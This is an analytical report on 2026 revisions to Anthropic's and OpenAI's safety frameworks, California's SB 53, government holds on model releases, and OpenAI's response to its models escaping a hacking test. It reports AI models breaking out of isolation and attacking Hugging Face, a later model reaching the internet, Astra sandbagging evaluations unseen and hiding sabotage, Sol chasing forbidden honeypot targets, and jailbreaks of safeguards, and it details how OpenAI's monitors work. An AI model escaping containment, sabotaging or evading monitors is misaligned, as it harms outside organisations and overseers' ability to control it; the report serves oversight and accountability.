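Anthropic updated its roadmap on 2 April, 37 days after publishing it, because it had met two of the goals. It had launched the moonshot security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for those projects.

This is how the roadmap is supposed to work, but these goals were an easy test. One was to begin something and the other was to write a report. A company that meets a goal within six weeks had probably done much of the work before setting it. The harder test will come when Anthropic misses a goal that would have made its systems measurably safer.

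On the same day, Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy, in which it said it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is, even where the policy did not require it. By July it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy did not cover. That wording is more favorable to pausing but still does not commit Anthropic to it.

In version 3.1, Anthropic also settled an ambiguity in the AI research threshold. A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" might double either the pace at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the pace. The choice matters because researchers could become twice as productive well before progress doubled, as they would still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. Anthropic said on its policy page that the amendment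 did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, made to express its original intention better.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in the same month. The policy did not require it to restrict who could use the model. The company planned to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it had already applied to models on general release. It had to report on the risk of sabotage. If it judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than the models in its last risk report, it also had to publish a discussion of the difference.

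Results on cyberattacks could not have triggered a requirement either, because the policy no longer covered them. If such results led Anthropic to limit access, it did so at its own discretion. The company does not mention Mythos Preview in the policy's change log, so nothing there indicates that any result from the model prompted an amendment.

Anthropic issued version 3.2 on 29 April, giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review.

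### A new weapons threshold, two weeks before Mythos 5

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. It said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" and cited no test result. The new wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose change log lists no further revision of this threshold.

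| | Version 3.0 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" to make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier, from design to dissemination |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
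| How bad the weapon could be | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None given | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023, when it would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |

Anthropic's revision widened the threshold to include weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but narrowed it considerably by requiring the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process. A model could have crossed the old threshold by greatly speeding up several steps of the work, but it would not cross the new one if it left a step that only a specialist can do.

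The new wording is in some ways better. The old phrase, "significantly help", could describe a good search engine. With the new wording, an evaluator can at least try to find out whether a team with a model can do what would otherwise require a particular kind of expert.

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors, but found that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

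Those two statements would have been hard to reconcile under the February wording. Having accepted that the model gave capable attackers significant help, Anthropic would have had to argue that the weapons would not do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the May wording, it could accept the help and still say that the model did not replace the specialist. The revision therefore made the finding easier to reach. It is unclear whether it reversed the result, because Anthropic might have found the model below the old threshold on that argument, and it did not publish a determination under both wordings.

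A system card takes time to prepare, so Anthropic was probably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the threshold. A change with that timing needs a reason independent of the model, and the one general phrase in the change log is a weak reason. Anthropic could have avoided doubt about whether the model prompted the change by applying the old threshold to Mythos 5 and the new one to later models.

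But crossing the line would have had smaller consequences than a year earlier. In 2025, a model that crossed CBRN-4, the old policy's closest equivalent, would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to wait until it had them. Under both 2026 wordings, Anthropic's own plan was to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers about the most likely threats. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the line would not have required the company to hold the model back. By Karnofsky's reasoning, this should have made an unwelcome finding easier to accept, so it is harder to see why the wording had to change when it did.

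### Version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy again on 8 July. It had found a further problem with the AI research threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". By this version, Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably caused by the automation of research.

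For the second, progress must reach double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The company gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year. Together they give a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

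9 × 9 = 81.

This is a high bar. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, training methods would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3). That is three years' normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to triple the speed of that work. If AI only doubled it, training methods would become 9 times as efficient and the combined gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), or one and a half years' progress in one.

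Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not apply if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, a chip shortage might cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI might bring it back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with having no AI help, but the overall rate would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic made this exception because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall trend might well stay steady. The exception is consistent with that aim, but it also means that models could be doing a very large share of the company's research before the threshold is met. Much of the policy's compulsory outside review depends on that threshold.

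Version 3.4 also changes how Anthropic shares its risk reports. If it redacts the public version, it now has to say so. It also has to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance, as it had previously promised. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for narrowing internal access. In February, it had relied on the many employees who would see the full report to object if the public version left out too much, so the change leaves fewer people able to do that.

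Anthropic has also narrowed which internal models its risk reports cover since February. In version 3.0, a model used only inside the company could be included because of any of the listed dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, it can be included only because of the risks of misaligned behaviour and automated research. There is a case for this, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, though they could still steal it. But a reader would not learn of the change from the log, where Anthropic mentions a new cut-off date for the reports and a refined approach to updates on individual models.

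## 2026: laws and governments gain a say in revisions

In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, California had already made large AI developers liable for breaking their own published safety frameworks. The law did not prevent the withdrawal, because it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and gives a reason. Governments had a more visible effect that year when they intervened in particular releases.

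### What a developer owes when it changes its framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification.

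A company that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. The state's attorney general enforces the law. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks periodically, record changes in a changelog, and send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

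Both sets of rules let developers decide most of the commitments in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53 as asking companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. *Silent Revision* points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Neither California nor the EU requires a company to identify every commitment it has changed, so a company that weakened ten commitments could justify the revision as a whole without listing them.

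The 30 days also start when the company makes the change, so it could rewrite a threshold, release a model under the new version and publish the rewrite four weeks later. A prosecutor might argue that the old text still applied in the meantime. Anthropic's first policy was stricter on this point, because it required the company to record a change in the policy before acting on it. Under the European code, companies should tell the AI Office much sooner, but they don't have to tell the public that early.

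### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to cover their legal duties and kept their older frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

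| | Preparedness Framework of 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of people | No longer tracked | Covered, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no levels |
| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
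| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on four conditions | No equivalent clause |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm, probably because of the European rules, but it is weaker on what happens at the top level. OpenAI describes the most dangerous cyber models in almost the same words in both documents, but promises to halt their development only in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI deleted that promise, it might not have to change the document it has designated under SB 53, so the 30-day duty might not apply.

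A lawyer could dispute this, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company approves releases. But OpenAI would have had little need to separate the documents if it meant both to be binding.

There is a good reason for the separation, since a company would publish fewer ambitious statements if it risked a fine for each one. But readers may hear that SB 53 made safety frameworks binding and wrongly assume that this includes the best-known one.

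OpenAI's lawyers also oversee revisions to the new document and determine which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that either must approve them. It promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, which matches California's deadline.

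Anthropic makes a similar promise in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. *Silent Revision* found that the framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its hosting site. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but have no official copy to check this against. For its voluntary policy, by contrast, Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2.

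### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. This was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as a precaution. The company used three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

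Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers and help for other organizations' cyber defenders. If OpenAI deploys the model widely inside its own systems, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives staff, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

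OpenAI had addressed the point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant they were necessary when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it would make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

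Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

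The system card contains mixed evidence about the model's long-range autonomy. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. But OpenAI took its own network tests as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this kind of autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

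That admission considerably weakens OpenAI's case. The company applied safeguards for cyber ability because it could not rule out the danger, but went without them for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was dangerous. It did not explain why it treated uncertainty differently in the two cases.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model only after the fact. It accepted that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. OpenAI hardly claimed to have met the rule, so the dispute was about whether it applied.

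SB 53 handles this kind of reinterpretation poorly. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework on the day of the release, it would have changed what triggers a safeguard. That is a material change in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI would have had to publish a justification by 7 March. Because it described the condition as what it had meant all along, OpenAI could take the view that it had modified nothing. To its credit, it published its reading with the model, so outsiders could at least object.

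It is also unclear which document the law required OpenAI to follow. The Frontier Governance Framework has no matching rule on internal use of a model with High cyber ability, so the accusation would be much harder to make under that document alone. OpenAI's copy is undated, and the company may or may not have adopted it by February.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, after newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, critics raised the issue again in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026). Johnston argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan reported no outcome to the February complaint. The July attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough in February to require the safeguards, but models that can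 work alone for days seem to need them even on OpenAI's reading.

### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and the creation of a public nuisance. It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on SB 53.

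Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

No court has ruled on these claims. The deception claim matters for the two-document arrangement because a company can mislead people with a voluntary promise as easily as with a compulsory one. If California wins on that claim, moving a promise out of the SB 53 framework will protect a developer less than it might expect.

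The attorneys general of fifteen other states had already written to OpenAI in a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records of the attack and asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced, complex cyberattacks until it could show that it ran them safely. They mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy law and threatened action but had not yet taken any.

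Their concern was reasonable, since the models had escaped during such an evaluation. But OpenAI needs demanding cyber tests to find out whether a model has reached its Critical level. If it stopped these tests but kept training models, it would know less about them as they became more dangerous. A demand to stop testing makes most sense alongside a demand to stop building, which the letter did not make.

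OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security. This would add a duty before release, the period when the July attack took place.

In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Office has challenged any company over a revision.

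### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US federal government affected releases more directly, and without using any company's safety framework. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

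Anthropic cut off American users because the government's order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationalities in real time. The order did not require this but was still the cause, since Anthropic objected to it and had no other immediate way to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

The evidence behind the directive is known largely from Anthropic's account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write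 code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. This argument from marginal risk is fairly strong because Anthropic compared the models on the same task instead of assuming that rivals were as dangerous.

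Anthropic and the government disagreed about what counts as a failed safeguard. Anthropic had designed Fable 5's protections to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to keep other jailbreaks narrow, and had warned at launch that people would probably find both kinds eventually. It thought the government was treating a single narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a model, and said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

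GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released to the public in February, gives some idea of how far the standard had moved. Before the release, OpenAI's testers had found six universal jailbreaks of the model's main cyber monitor, and the UK's AI Security Institute had built another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it had other layers of protection. Fable 5 had no known universal jailbreak when the government acted. The comparison is imperfect because the model underneath Fable 5 was far better at hacking. That is a good reason to demand more of its safeguards, but no government had published a rule stating how much more.

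On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change.

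Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the technique really exposed nothing dangerous, the classifier made the product slightly worse and added little safety, though it helped get the model back online.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government thus obtained new commitments on cyberattacks, a danger for which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. The commitments did not amend that policy.

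Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. Under the proposal, a jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale could make government action more predictable, but the companies would have written the first draft of the standard for when a government should step in.

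### The request that limited GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company limited the release at the request of the US government, which had seen its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved the customers individually.

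OpenAI also cited safety uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol gradually, since benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. It had concluded that Sol was below its Critical level for cyberattacks because the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and parts of possible attacks, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The two reasons probably explain different things. OpenAI might well have released the model in stages anyway, but it said the government's request was why it limited access to a few partners known to the government. Its framework did not require that limit. OpenAI agreed to it because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release, but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

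This was formally a request, not an order, but OpenAI received it just after the government had shown the effect an order could have. Fortune described the company as acting under pressure from the administration. It is hard to know how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

OpenAI had made the model more widely available by late July. The request delayed access for most customers by a few weeks but did not change the company's thresholds, so a reader comparing versions of the Preparedness Framework would not see that the request had influenced OpenAI's decisions that summer.

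### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

An auditor with enough access could settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders had to rely on a system card. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and it is unclear whether an auditor would review changes to a company's rules or only check compliance with the current ones. If auditors check only compliance, a developer could pass by rewriting a rule before the audit.

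## July to November 2026: OpenAI changes its rules after its models escaped a test environment

The July attack that led California to sue OpenAI began as a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, in an environment cut off from the internet. The models escaped that environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next four months OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, rated a model "Critical" for the first time, released that model two days later, and withheld its successor.

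### The assumptions that failed in July

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models had carried it out. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models had devised their own plan, which involved tens of thousands of automated actions. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model in its technical report of 26 August, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

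The attack disproved two assumptions. One was that isolation would contain a model during a test. OpenAI has since accepted that isolation alone cannot hold its most capable models.

The other was that the company could leave some test runs unmonitored because they carried little risk. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used every day and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

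That was a circular way to choose safeguards. A company runs a hacking evaluation to find out how well a model can hack, so it can't safely use a guess about the answer to decide how closely to watch the test. The two assumptions also depended on each other. An unmonitored run is fairly safe if the isolation holds, but nobody is watching the model if the isolation fails.

OpenAI had recently received a milder warning. Its staff saw kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed while they were trying out a model designed to work for long periods. The company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It described this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

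OpenAI first responded to the attack by stopping all research jobs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the incident for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune that it would publish a report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It announced many of its remedies on 18 August, eight days before the report came out, so outsiders could not at first check whether they matched what had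 gone wrong.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI made its next change after testing Astra, a model it was preparing for release, in early August. It found large advances in hacking and in working without supervision. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

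Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts thought the July attack showed OpenAI's models had already reached this level. In June OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because it had not produced a complete working attack on its own. On 7 August the company still listed Sol as High, even though Sol was one of the models involved in July. That rating is defensible if the research model carried out most of the attack, or if Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target as the framework uses the term. But the second condition closely resembles what happened, and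 the incident was at least a reason to review the June rating.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The company therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved acting through tools. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organizations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

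This was a precautionary activation like the one for ChatGPT agent a year earlier, but it was more disruptive because it slowed research as well as adding protections to a product. OpenAI continued work that met the new controls rather than halting all development, which is consistent with a rule that requires safeguards during development.

### The August pause and the new monitoring rules

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The model often uses tools and runs code, so a training run can go wrong in much the same way as a test. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that the model would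 behave as intended. Many research jobs involving Astra or hacking remained on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to accept unless it means that the attack was not the only cause. OpenAI listed the attack as one of two developments behind the changes, and two weeks later it said the pause came after the incident and served to strengthen its training systems.

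Under the new rules, OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools, including use outside training and testing.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

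OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have a separate 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

The second limit matters more because it makes doubt a reason to stop the run. It resembles the rule that a company must treat a model as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise, but it applies to a single run in progress. The two limits still add up to an hour, and the first starts only after the system has noticed something. In August the rule also depended on staff deciding to press the button.

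OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored models used to produce output (inference). The Next Web overstated this by calling it a fifth of the machine, since the 20% applies only to monitored work. If that work made up half of the company's inference, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The figure is also an estimate, so OpenAI could adopt a method that uses less compute without breaking a promise. The 30-minute limits are a better standard for judging the company later.

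OpenAI also tightened isolation by requiring several barriers between risky jobs and the internet, so that one failure alone does not let a model out. It now has its own models attack those barriers continuously. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but gave no figure for how much is enough.

That omission mattered on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Ten days earlier, it had planned to first use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. When OpenAI disclosed the restart, it said that the new requirements were in place, but it did not report the results of the smaller runs or say which results would have kept the large run on hold. Some smaller experiments stayed paused.

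### From a Critical rating to a release

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the restart and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had three main kinds of evidence for this conclusion.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and built complete attacks from them.

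The expert assessment is the strongest evidence because memory cannot explain it. Even so, OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. The company could have argued from that word that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious reading. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, and it later said it believed Astra did.

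The finding had smaller consequences for OpenAI than it would have had three weeks earlier, because the company announced in the same document that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI never declared a model Critical while also declaring its safeguards inadequate. One explanation is that the precaution of 7 August worked and gave the company time to prepare. But a company also finds it much easier to admit that a model is dangerous once it believes it can still sell the model. Karnofsky had described the same pressure at Anthropic.

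OpenAI's argument for release had two parts, one about people misusing Astra and one about Astra misbehaving on its own. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations with classifiers, looked for abuse afterwards and applied stricter limits to accounts that seemed risky. It also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

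In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). The argument for release therefore depends a good deal on OpenAI's other safeguards, for which it gave no comparable figure in that announcement.

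To guard against misbehaviour, OpenAI relied on Astra's training and on monitoring that could stop a task partway through. It also said that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but it has little bearing on the risk from internal testing, where the attack took place without those safeguards.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

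The same document weakened the case by reporting that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break security rules.

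That is a fair distinction, but monitoring was one of the safeguards meant to make release acceptable, and it had become less reliable in the model where it was most needed. The Preparedness Framework had no rule for this situation because both dangers were still only research categories.

### How the attack became a test

OpenAI based a new evaluation on the July attack. Its staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test the models had been taking in July, and placed them in a honeypot, a simulated environment with tempting targets set as a trap. A model could work on its task or try to break into the surrounding security systems.

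GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none and still solved some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block a model, so the result reflects the models' own behaviour.

This was a good use of the incident. If OpenAI had only repaired the broken barrier, it would have learned little about whether its next model would try to cross one. The 56% result also shows that the July behaviour was not a one-off, at least for Sol in conditions like these.

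Zero is harder to interpret. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in its announcement, and a run of clean results can only put a limit on how often a failure occurs. The usual approximation for the upper end of a 95% interval after no failures in n independent tests is

3 / n.

After 100 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To exclude a rate above one in 10,000, OpenAI would need about 30,000 clean tests. Such low rates matter because the company runs models in very large numbers. In one project, it set 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of attacking something, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would.

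The test also resembles a failure OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope, so the result shows that the training worked in this kind of setting. A test with a different temptation could rank the two models differently. Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI warned that the figures described behaviour under test conditions without cyber safeguards, not ordinary use of its products.

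### The September breach and an eleven-day halt

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model escaped. While working on a training task, it found a configuration mistake, gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The consequences were far smaller than in July, but the new barriers had failed at their main purpose of containing the model.

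The monitoring did much better. It flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for either dismissing an alert or pausing the activity, but the limit applied only to alerts with the highest priority, and it is unclear whether this was one of them.

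OpenAI also ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as the one in September would have come before the break-in. This test overstates how well the system works a little, because OpenAI designed it after learning what had happened in July, but the system also caught the September breach, which was a new event.

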